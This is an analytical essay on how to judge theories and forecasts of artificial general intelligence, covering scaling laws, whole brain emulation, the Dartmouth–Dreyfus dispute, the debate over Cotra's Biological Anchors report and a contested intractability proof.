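Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish goals that need only hard work and money ("grind") from goals that need an idea nobody has had ("insight"). People can often predict grind quite well. Project managers, for instance, are often good at estimating how long a project will take, provided they aren't directly involved in it. Their example of a goal that needs insight is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians had worked on it for more than 150 years, and nobody had a sound way to predict when someone would prove it.

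A simple model shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that AGI needs one new idea, that the chance of someone having it is the same every year, and that the average wait is 20 years. The probability of still waiting after t years is then

e^(−t/20)

and the middle 80% of possible waits run from 2 to 46 years. Now suppose that AGI needs 100 small improvements, one after another, with an average wait of a fifth of a year for each. The average total is still 20 years, but early and late improvements mostly cancel out. The middle 80% now runs only from about 17 to 23 years. In general, with n equal steps, the standard deviation is 20/√n years.

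Armstrong and colleagues attribute the regularity of Moore's law to the number of engineers involved, which is so large that individual successes and failures average out. Chip design needs ideas too, so the distinction is one of degree, and predictability depends on whether progress comes from many small ideas or a few large ones. The model also makes forecasting look easier than it is, because it assumes a known average wait, and nobody knows the average wait for a single unprecedented idea.

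Most forecasts based on Moore's law assume that once computers are powerful enough, people will be able to develop AGI through steady work. This sufficiency assumption needs its own argument. Armstrong and colleagues thought that very few theories of AI included a convincing one. Their main example of a theory that did was whole brain emulation.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the plan in a 2008 roadmap. Technicians would first scan a preserved brain finely enough to record its cells and connections. Software would then turn the images into a working model of each neuron. Finally, a computer would run the model and connect it to a real or simulated body. If this works, people could build an intelligent machine without understanding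 intelligence.

Progress on scanning is relatively easy to check. Biologists published a wiring map of a nematode worm's 302 neurons in 1986. The FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. The MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which contains about half a billion connections, in 2025.

A forecaster could extend these figures to the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. The number of neurons mapped doubled about every 4.3 years from the worm to the fly, and another 19 doublings at that rate would take more than 80 years. But the mouse map came out only a year after the fly map and has roughly ten times as many connections, so a forecaster who plots connections will get a much earlier date. There are too few maps to tell which rate is right. Even for this well-understood step, then, a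 reader has good reason to believe that scanning will improve, but no reliable date for a human scan.

Interpretation is harder than scanning. Decades after biologists mapped the worm's nervous system, researchers were still trying to reproduce its behaviour from the map. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of how strongly they affect one another and how their connections change as the animal learns. The plan also assumes that a scan can capture everything relevant. If the chemistry inside each cell matters, scanners will have to record far more and computers simulate far more. Interpretation may also need new ideas, so the claim that steady work is enough is more plausible for scanning than for the plan as a whole.

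Still, whole brain emulation can be tested unusually early, and Armstrong and colleagues credit it with testable predictions about the near and medium future. If researchers have a complete map of a fly's brain but can't make a simulated fly behave like a real one, they will have found a fault in the plan long before anyone scans a human brain. Success would be evidence for the theory, even though a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

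### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that current AI methods will lead to AGI if developers keep adding computing power and data, with only incremental improvements to the methods themselves. It relies on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known version in 2022:

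L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of a text.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of pieces of text in the training data.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited N and D, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers find by fitting the formula to models they have already trained.

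Suppose a and b are both 0.3. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, using ten times as many parameters halves the second term, and using ten times as much text halves the third. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving the part of the error that can be removed takes about 100 times as much compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 100.

With such a formula, developers can train a series of small models and predict the loss of a much larger one. They can check the prediction as soon as they have trained the larger model, so they get the quick feedback that AGI forecasters lack. Sarma and colleagues report that scaling laws have been remarkably consistent over several orders of magnitude, which is good evidence that the curve will extend somewhat further.

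The formula also shows how progress could stall. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the available high-quality, human-written public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. If D stops growing, no increase in N can bring the loss below E + B/D^b. Developers can add model-written text, but whether it can fully replace human text is an open question.

A lower loss doesn't translate directly into greater intelligence, because L is an average over every word. Suppose one word in 10,000 depends on a difficult piece of reasoning. If a model learned to do that reasoning and its error on those words fell by 5 units, L would fall by only 0.0005, although the model might have gained an important ability. A model can also lower its loss by learning more trivia, without becoming much more intelligent.

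Ability can also appear to jump while the underlying improvement is smooth. If a problem takes ten steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the whole problem 11% of the time. At 95% per step it solves 60% of such problems, and at 99% it solves 90%. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which apparently sudden jumps in ability became steady improvements once researchers used a smoother measure. This counts against predictions of sudden leaps and suggests that abilities may be more predictable than they look.

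Believers in scaling point to how broad the improvement has been. Models first trained to predict text became competent at programming, mathematics and medicine. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts' 90%. This is stronger evidence than a falling loss, though not as strong as it looks. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed it 57% of the time, so it may have seen some of the test during training.

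Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan, and that scaling them up won't provide either. Some also argue that these models can't invent the methods that would overcome their limits. If so, AGI requires a human insight, which faster AI research won't necessarily bring sooner.

Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at models whose training costs $10 billion or more. Supporters and critics of the scaling hypothesis both expect such models to have a lower loss and better test scores, so those results would not help to choose between the two views. The two sides disagree about whether the models will handle new kinds of task, long chains of reasoning, and questions about cause and effect. Reliable success there would support the hypothesis, and continued failure despite a huge increase in computing would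 count against it. But nobody has a dependable way to tell real generalisation from recombination of the training data, so the losing side could dispute the test.

If scaling is enough, this theory has the clearest known path to AGI, because companies are already following it. But the formula has no variable for time and does not specify a value of L at which a model becomes generally intelligent. To get a date, a forecaster has to add a trend in spending and computing power and choose a threshold, much as Cotra did.

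### Deutsch's case for explanations

Deutsch doesn't accept that better AI brings AGI any closer. *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, includes the point that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI". He considers AGI inevitable but very hard to build, and sees no sign that it is imminent.

Deutsch's reasons come from his view of science. The introduction to his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) says that he follows Popper in regarding scientific theories as "bold conjectures", which people can test against evidence but not derive from it. On this view, past observations don't justify any prediction without an explanation of what produced them. Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken illustrates this. A farmer feeds the chicken every morning, and it grows more confident that he will keep feeding it, until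 one morning he kills it. If the chicken had understood why the farmer was feeding it, it would have drawn a very different conclusion from the same data.

For AGI, the missing explanation is how a mind creates new ideas. In *Creative blocks*, Deutsch argues that the ability that sets the human brain apart is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities", and that nobody can specify it the way programmers specify a program's other functions. According to io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, he thinks AI will need a major breakthrough in our understanding of the mind, with help from philosophers. If he is right, Popper's argument that nobody can foresee future knowledge would apply fully to AGI.

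The obvious objection to Deutsch is that Moore's law gave good predictions for decades although nobody agreed on why it held. His defenders could say that chip makers did have partial explanations, such as competition and a shared schedule, or that people remember Moore's law only because it succeeded. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts weaken the second defense somewhat, because they cover many technologies besides chips.

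So an unexplained trend can justify a forecast of the same quantity, with a measured margin of error. Deutsch's demand for an explanation is much more reasonable when the forecaster uses a trend in one thing to predict another, such as using cheaper computing to predict the creation of a mind.

Deutsch's own theory should be judged with the same tools. One could draw from it the claim that no program built with known techniques will ever create a new explanation. To make this claim refutable, he would have to say what a program must do to count as having created one. That is awkward for him, because he also holds that nobody can yet specify the ability to create explanations. Without such a criterion, a defender of the theory can dismiss every new achievement as AI rather than AGI.

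According to io9, Deutsch also opened his 2012 essay by noting that six decades of research had brought virtually no progress. But expecting more failure because of past failure is extending a trend. The record looks very different now that there are large language models.

Deutsch's theory gives no date either. If AGI depends on one idea that nobody can foresee, we should expect no sign of AGI the year before someone has that idea, so the absence of signs can't show that AGI is far away. Someone who accepts his whole argument should forecast a wide range of dates, including some early ones, rather than confidently predict a late one.

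### Disagreements about history

Fisher and Severini doubt that technical evidence can settle these disputes. They argue that anyone with a view on AI's long-term effects has to answer three questions. Is intelligence possible outside biology, and would we recognise it? How much of history should a forecaster use, and how far ahead can anyone predict? Will technological progress accelerate, stay steady or stall? They consider the answers "not liable to scientific proof".

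To explain the last question, they compare innovations with bottlenecks, the problems that hold up further progress. If innovations grow faster than bottlenecks, progress accelerates towards something like Kurzweil's singularity. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if bottlenecks grow faster, it stagnates. Two people can look at the same chart of computing power and still disagree, because one sees history as a long process of acceleration and expects AGI to continue it, while the other sees a series of accidents and thinks the next one could change everything.

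Some forecasters hide such beliefs unintentionally. Fisher and Severini observe that Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of AI experts instead. But many of those experts may have taken their predicted dates from the same arguments. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

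People who expect AGI soon have more to prove, because they need a favourable answer to all three questions. If someone gives each favourable answer an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is only 51%. But sceptics who confidently claim that AGI won't come also need to support that claim.

Fisher and Severini are right that no single experiment will decide between two views of history, but they understate how much evidence can help answer the questions involved. Hindcasts show how quickly forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. Economists can measure whether research productivity is falling. One working AGI would prove that intelligence is possible outside biology, at least to anyone who judges intelligence by behaviour. Forecasters must still choose a comparison, because nobody can establish beforehand whether building AGI resembles improving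 a chip or proving the Riemann hypothesis. That choice affects the predicted date more than most of the numbers in a forecast.

Fisher and Severini would like philosophers, historians and political theorists to join the debate. These scholars might well find assumptions that engineers miss, but readers would then have more experts to choose between, and Armstrong and colleagues know of no evidence that people are good at choosing. In their own case studies, the founders of AI who met at Dartmouth in 1956 should by every reasonable measure have been more reliable than their critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but Dreyfus turned out to be more reliable.

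## How well judging theories has worked

In 1955 four scientists sought funding for a summer of research on what they called artificial intelligence. In 1965 Dreyfus compared the field to alchemy. A reader that year could have judged both arguments on their merits, and Armstrong and colleagues reconstruct the probable result.

### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

The four scientists were John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, both mathematicians; Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's 701 computer; and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They wanted ten people to work for two months at Dartmouth College in 1956. Their proposal started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would look for ways to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve,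 and improve themselves. The four expected a significant advance on at least one of these that summer.

Armstrong and colleagues think this plan deserved a good deal of trust at the time. Some of the organisers had built computers or programming languages, so they had direct experience of what worked. They broke the problem into parts and offered simple models of some of those parts. They knew that a machine can't just search through every possibility, that everyday language differs from formal language, and that real components fail.

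Computers were also already doing long calculations that had once required very able people. Nobody had yet noticed what people now call Moravec's paradox, that recognising a chair may be much harder for a machine than doing advanced mathematics. So it was reasonable to think that a computer that could do the mathematics would soon be able to process an English sentence.

A sceptic in 1955 could still have found weak points. Philosophers had long described the subtleties of the mind, and the early successes in logic might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory (about nine kilobytes). Anyone who expected intelligence from machines of that size had to believe that most of the brain's processing is wasted. Armstrong and colleagues consider this assumption neither obviously wrong nor obviously right for its time.

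They call the proposal's predictions very wrong, because all the tasks turned out to be far harder than it suggested. Taken literally, though, it promised little more than a significant advance, and one could call the program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the workshop, which could prove theorems in logic, such an advance. Forecasts with rash dates came later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which plainly did not happen.

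Dreyfus's *Alchemy and AI*, written for RAND, appeared in the same year. He described a pattern in AI research of early success leading to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He argued that people use context to resolve the many ambiguities of human language and recognise objects largely through unconscious processes, and that computers work quite differently. He concluded that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run they would have to consider non-digital machines.

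A careful reader had good reasons to doubt him. He had no background in computing and was contradicting people who did. His field, philosophy, had contributed little to AI apart from logic. He also compared his opponents to alchemists, which made it easy for them to ignore him. In his favour, he knew the research well and made claims that evidence could contradict. Armstrong and colleagues don't think these strengths were enough to justify siding with an outsider, but for decades he was much nearer the truth than the experts.

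Dreyfus also overstated his case, as critics of AI often do. He thought decent chess programs were a long way off, but in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. By 2014 computers could beat every human at chess, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and produce understandable translations, though Armstrong and colleagues could still write that nobody had accomplished the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. That is no longer true, so Dreyfus's predictions look less accurate now than they did then.

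| Claim | In 2014 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth: machines can learn to use language | Not yet achieved | Largely achieved |
| Dartmouth: people can describe intelligence precisely enough to program it | Little sign of it | Still little sign, since developers train models instead |
| Dreyfus: the optimism of the 1960s will fade | Correct | Correct |
| Dreyfus: computers can't deal with ambiguity and context | Mostly correct | Mostly wrong |
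| Dreyfus: digital computers are near their limit | Doubtful | Wrong |

Language models also solve many problems that only people could solve in 1955. METR found that AI did much to speed up Anthropic's own research, which suggests that even the fourth aim, machines that improve themselves, is no longer pure speculation.

But developers achieved this by training large networks on examples of text, from which the networks learned context, rather than by writing precise rules for what words mean. Dreyfus was therefore right about the method that dominated AI in his day, but wrong to conclude that digital computers would fail. The Dartmouth organisers deserve some credit for the method that worked, since they listed neural networks among their topics.

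In 1965, Dreyfus was the better guide to whether machines would match people within twenty years, but the computer scientists were better on whether a digital computer could ever hold a conversation. Their knowledge of what machines might do gave them very little idea of how long it would take.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the computer scientists of 1965, even without knowing the outcome, should at least have accepted that Dreyfus might be right, and then watched whether the cycle of excitement and disappointment he described continued. That would have taken little effort, and by the mid-1970s, when governments were cutting funds for AI, they would have had a reason to change their minds.

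### The dispute over Biological Anchors

The arguments over Cotra's *Biological Anchors* make a better test in one respect, because nobody has to guess what a careful reader would have thought of the report. Hundreds of careful readers discussed it, and her critics published their objections in 2021 and 2022. "Too late" here still only means later than forecasters' current dates.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has argued about AGI dates since he was a teenager, attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The piece is an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Cotra's employer Open Philanthropy and others, so he invented his opponents' lines.

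In his view, the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. The amount needed falls as knowledge grows, and AGI becomes possible when the rising supply reaches that amount. Forecasters have a good graph of the supply, but they have no graph of the knowledge and don't know how the amount needed depends on knowledge, so a better graph of the supply doesn't help them.

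He argues that biology can't fill the gap, because a machine would use computing differently from a brain. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. If we can infer a machine's needs from a brain's consumption, the inference should work for watts as well as for calculations.

This is a good argument against treating the brain's computing power as a threshold, but a much weaker argument that computing power is irrelevant to progress. More computing has made AI models better for years, as Moravec expected, whereas giving a model more electricity without more computing doesn't make it more intelligent.

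Yudkowsky also brought up Platt's law, a joke by the writer Charles Platt that strong AI is always thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a date of 2050, which fits the joke. Yudkowsky imagines Open Philanthropy replying that its method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too, so the thirty-year gap is a coincidence. A forecast that stays at 2050 as the years pass doesn't follow Platt's law, so this is a reasonable reply, but it only helps if people would have chosen the same inputs in, say, 1990.

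Yudkowsky's most useful objection, which is less famous, concerns Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. He applied this assumption to the past. If it were true, a program using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which first reached that level about ten years later. A language model using methods from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, from 2019, with about twice its computing power.

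He thought both results were absurd. In 2006 researchers had hardly begun to train networks of more than a few layers, and adding computing power to the methods of the day soon stopped helping. He hadn't run the experiments, so he was relying on the reader's knowledge of the field. But he was questioning the input that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later blamed for most of the error, and he was right about the direction in which it was off. Cotra's rate came from matching an old result with less computing power, whereas the Go and GPT-2 examples are about reaching a new one.

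### Right for which reason?

Alexander credits Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, with finding the error. Nostalgebraist's main objection was that Cotra's model only repackaged the assumption that Moore's law will continue, because with enough doublings the available computing power passes any threshold. Almost as an aside, he objected to how little work had gone into the forecast for algorithms. Cotra had admitted this, and he criticized her for spending her time on the wrong things, not for the admission.

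The charge about Moore's law hasn't turned out to matter much, and the real problem was in the aside. Nostalgebraist had shown that the figure was poorly supported, but not that it was too low. A reader who took his advice would have trusted 2050 less without knowing whether to expect an earlier or later date. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* similarly argued that the report shouldn't reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. The report's estimates of the computing needed covered more than 20 orders of magnitude.

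Yudkowsky, by contrast, did say the date was too late, but his backtest wasn't his main reason. He expected researchers to look for more efficient ways to build AGI and to find one well before 2050. As Alexander restates the argument, either deep learning succeeds early or people have time to invent something better, and both lead to a date before 2050. Alexander thinks deep learning has brought the dates forward and that nothing since 2020 deserves to be called a new paradigm.

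Yudkowsky's defenders dispute the last part. Since 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them use more computing power while working on an answer, and the defenders regard this as the sort of change he meant. Alexander thinks it was too small to explain Cotra's error. Yudkowsky wrote that even a "relatively small paradigm shift" within deep learning would throw off her numbers, so almost any important invention could count in his favour.

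Before GPT-4 existed, he mostly suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size Cotra had calculated for a human brain, would behave about as GPT-4 would and not much better. Later models are much better than GPT-4, but developers have also changed how they train them, so the improvement doesn't clearly support either side.

Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponents ask how, if biology is no guide to how much computing AGI needs, he could know that Cotra's estimate was too high rather than merely unreliable. He concedes that the question has "some justice" to it. He replies that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about the date and that, separately, his own view of AI makes her dates look too late. Readers could check his argument for the first claim, but it led to "I don't know". His case for an earlier date rested on a view that he never set out as a calculation.

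His record of predictions gives no reason to accept that view without evidence. He recalls that in 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He may have learned from these mistakes, as he says.

### Can a corrected input rescue the model?

Alexander defends Cotra by correcting her inputs. He argues that her model was right that progress would come from more computing and about how to measure it, but went wrong because one figure was badly off and some smaller errors happened to be in the same direction.

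The arithmetic mostly supports him. Starting from 2020, the growth he attributes to Cotra gives a date of about 2042. Correcting only the figure for algorithms, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, makes effective compute grow 8.3-fold a year and moves the date to about 2033. Crox's date of around 2030 is earlier still, partly because he used a lower threshold.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a forecast should be judged by its conclusion. They say Cotra's forecast put AGI too late, and that a long report with equations deserves no extra credit if its answer is wrong. They have a serious argument. If someone multiplies five rough guesses, each typically off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about five, so such estimates often work. They fail when one of the guesses has no connection with the truth, because care with the other four can't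 make up for it.

The defenders see the evolution anchor as a sign of this, because the nervous systems of the nematode worms it includes have little to do with how humans became intelligent. They ask why anyone should trust the other estimates from a method that can produce one like that. Alexander can reply that the extreme anchors hardly affect the date. If so, the date depends on the middle anchor, and averaging over six anchors added less support than it seemed to.

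Cotra may also have had a date in mind before she chose her inputs. If she had started by assuming faster algorithmic progress, she might have found reasons to change another input until the date looked respectable again. One reason to doubt this is that very little research on the speed of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had few figures to choose from. But she assumed slower progress than the one main figure she had, and she could have adjusted several other parts of the model. Outsiders can't settle the question, and the same suspicion would fit almost any forecaster.

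The final forecast matters a great deal to someone who had to make plans in 2021, but a reader choosing a method for next time learns more from the corrected model, because Cotra had written down each input and others could replace the bad one. Yudkowsky's view contains no numbers to replace, so others can't correct it this way and can hardly test it. Even if he was the better forecaster, they wouldn't know how to forecast like him.

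Alexander warns that many readers of the criticisms concluded that, because the report was uncertain, they could ignore it and carry on as if AGI were remote. In fact, the report's forecast dates were too late. A weak input is a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions, unless there is evidence of which way the error goes.

### A proof that learning can't produce AGI?

Some theories of AI offer a proof instead of a forecast, which should make them the easiest to judge. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claimed to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like intelligence in any practical amount of time.

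Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who may use any learning method and draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance. They argue that even with these advantages the task is intractable, which means that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the situations. For situations of size n = 60, a method that takes n² steps needs 3,600, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10^18.

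In outline, the proof goes as follows.

1. There is a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. A person receives examples, each with an input and an answer, and a promise that either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The person has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for problems of that kind.
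2. Suppose that the engineer had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour from examples.
3. She could give it the examples from the hard problem as if they were examples of human behaviour.
4. If a perfect short program exists, her method has to return a program that beats guessing, and she can confirm this with new examples. If none exists, whatever the method returns will fail the check.
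5. Her method would therefore solve the hard problem quickly. Since that is almost certainly impossible, no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that existing systems which seem human-like are at best decoys, and that claims of imminent AGI are mistaken.

Later that year the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He accepts that the problem is hard but disputes the proof's third step. The proof requires a method that works on any collection of examples a short program could have produced, including ones constructed to be as difficult as possible. But an engineer only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is one highly structured collection, and nobody has shown that the difficult collections resemble it.

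A problem that is hard in general can be very easy in particular cases. No known method quickly factors every large number, but anyone can find a factor of a number that ends in zero. Showing that a particular number is hard to factor requires an argument about that number.

The proof never uses any fact about people, so every step still works if we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs of cats and dogs". It would then show that no practical method can learn to tell cats from dogs, but computers have done that for years. Yudkowsky's example of the 20 watts uses the same technique. Both apply the form of an argument to a case where everyone knows the answer, and show that it gives the wrong one.

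Guerzhoy describes two obstacles to repairing the proof. Its defenders would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to say which collections of examples it covers. They would also have to consider the learning method, because every real method finds some patterns more easily than others. A neural network might fail on most of the collections that short programs can produce and still do well on the ones that people produce.

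Language models already predict what people write next far better than chance, which seems to count against the view that the theorem covers real human behaviour. A defender could correctly answer that the theorem describes how difficulty grows with size, so success at one size doesn't contradict it. But for the same reason, the theorem can't rule out success at the sizes that matter for AGI.

Guerzhoy's objection doesn't show that learning will produce AGI. Human behaviour could still be a hard case for learning, and van Rooij and colleagues' claim could be true even though their proof doesn't establish it. Taken together, the two papers give readers no reason to change what they believed before.

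Still, judging the theory worked better here than in the other two cases. The critic needed no new data and didn't have to wait for a predicted date to arrive. He could point to a single premise because van Rooij and colleagues had written all of theirs down, whereas Dreyfus's opponents had to weigh a mixture of observations, analogies and insults. But the question of whether a proof is valid is also narrower, and answering it doesn't give a date for AGI.

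### Simple models against experts

Judging a theory usually means asking an expert, and psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s. In a typical study, a clinician predicts from a patient's file whether the patient will recover, and a formula makes the same prediction by adding up a few scores from the file. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies from medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16%.

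The formulas do better because they always combine the scores in the same way, not because they contain clever theories. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even formulas that give every score the same weight often beat experts. People are good at knowing what to look at but combine it inconsistently, and they may judge the same file differently on different days.

Forecasts of world events show a similar pattern. Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. On average they did worse than crude rules such as assuming that recent rates of change will continue. The experts who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many smaller ideas. Armstrong and colleagues accordingly list flexibility about theory among the signs of a good forecaster, along with a good record and a willingness to make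 clear predictions.

This is some of the best evidence for extending trends. People who do so can say that Tetlock's experts judged theories for a living, and that simple extrapolation predicted better than they did. Armstrong and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Kurzweil's generous grading of his own predictions, and advise paying more attention to his model than to his judgement.

However, Grove's formulas came from records of many patients whose outcomes were known, and Tetlock's crude rules continued a quantity from its own past. A forecast of next year's price of computing can draw on both kinds of data, but the step from computing to AGI can't, because there are no past outcomes with which to set the weights. A forecaster who writes that step into a formula is still making a judgement. The formula makes the judgement easier to inspect, but the studies give no reason to expect it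 to be more accurate.

*Biological Anchors* illustrates both points. Cotra started with a measured rate of about 1.7-fold a year, then used her judgement to lower it. If she had kept the measured rate, the wait in the calculation above would have been 18 years instead of 22. The measured rate would therefore have been more accurate than her adjusted one, but still far too low. Choosing a better task to measure would have required some theory of why algorithms improve.

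### Famous cases and hindsight

Three disputes are a small sample, and nobody picked them at random. People remember Dreyfus because he was an outsider who turned out to be right for decades. Other people in the 1960s also wrote that machines would never do certain things, and hardly anyone now studies the ones who were wrong. A reader who learned from Dreyfus's case to trust outsiders would do badly, and Armstrong and colleagues stress that such predictions are usually wrong. Cotra's report and its critics are also famous. Objections that led nowhere get less attention, but a reader in 2021 would have had to consider them too.

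Knowing the outcome also changes how an argument looks. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure historical conflict and told some of them how it ended. Those he told rated that ending as more probable than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The flaw in Cotra's figure for algorithms may likewise look more obvious now than it did before the outcome was known. Armstrong and colleagues try to correct for this effect by asking what a fair reader would have thought in 1955 or 1965, but they already knew the outcome.

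They also could judge only by what was known in 2014. If they had written in 2026, they might have judged the Dartmouth organisers more kindly and Dreyfus more harshly, so a verdict on a theory from the 1960s can still need revising sixty years later.

A handful of cases can prove little about how well someone judges theories. Suppose one person picks the better of two theories 70% of the time and another tosses a coin. The coin-tosser would get three disputes out of three right one time in eight, and it would typically take about 36 disputes before the results favoured the skilled judge by 20 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues examined five cases and write that their tools for assessing predictions "provide only weak evidence", though they still recommend using the tools.

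A fairer test would be to have people judge many ordinary, little-known theories now and to score their verdicts later. That would take a few years for theories about benchmark scores or chip prices, but for theories of AGI it would take as long as checking the forecast dates.
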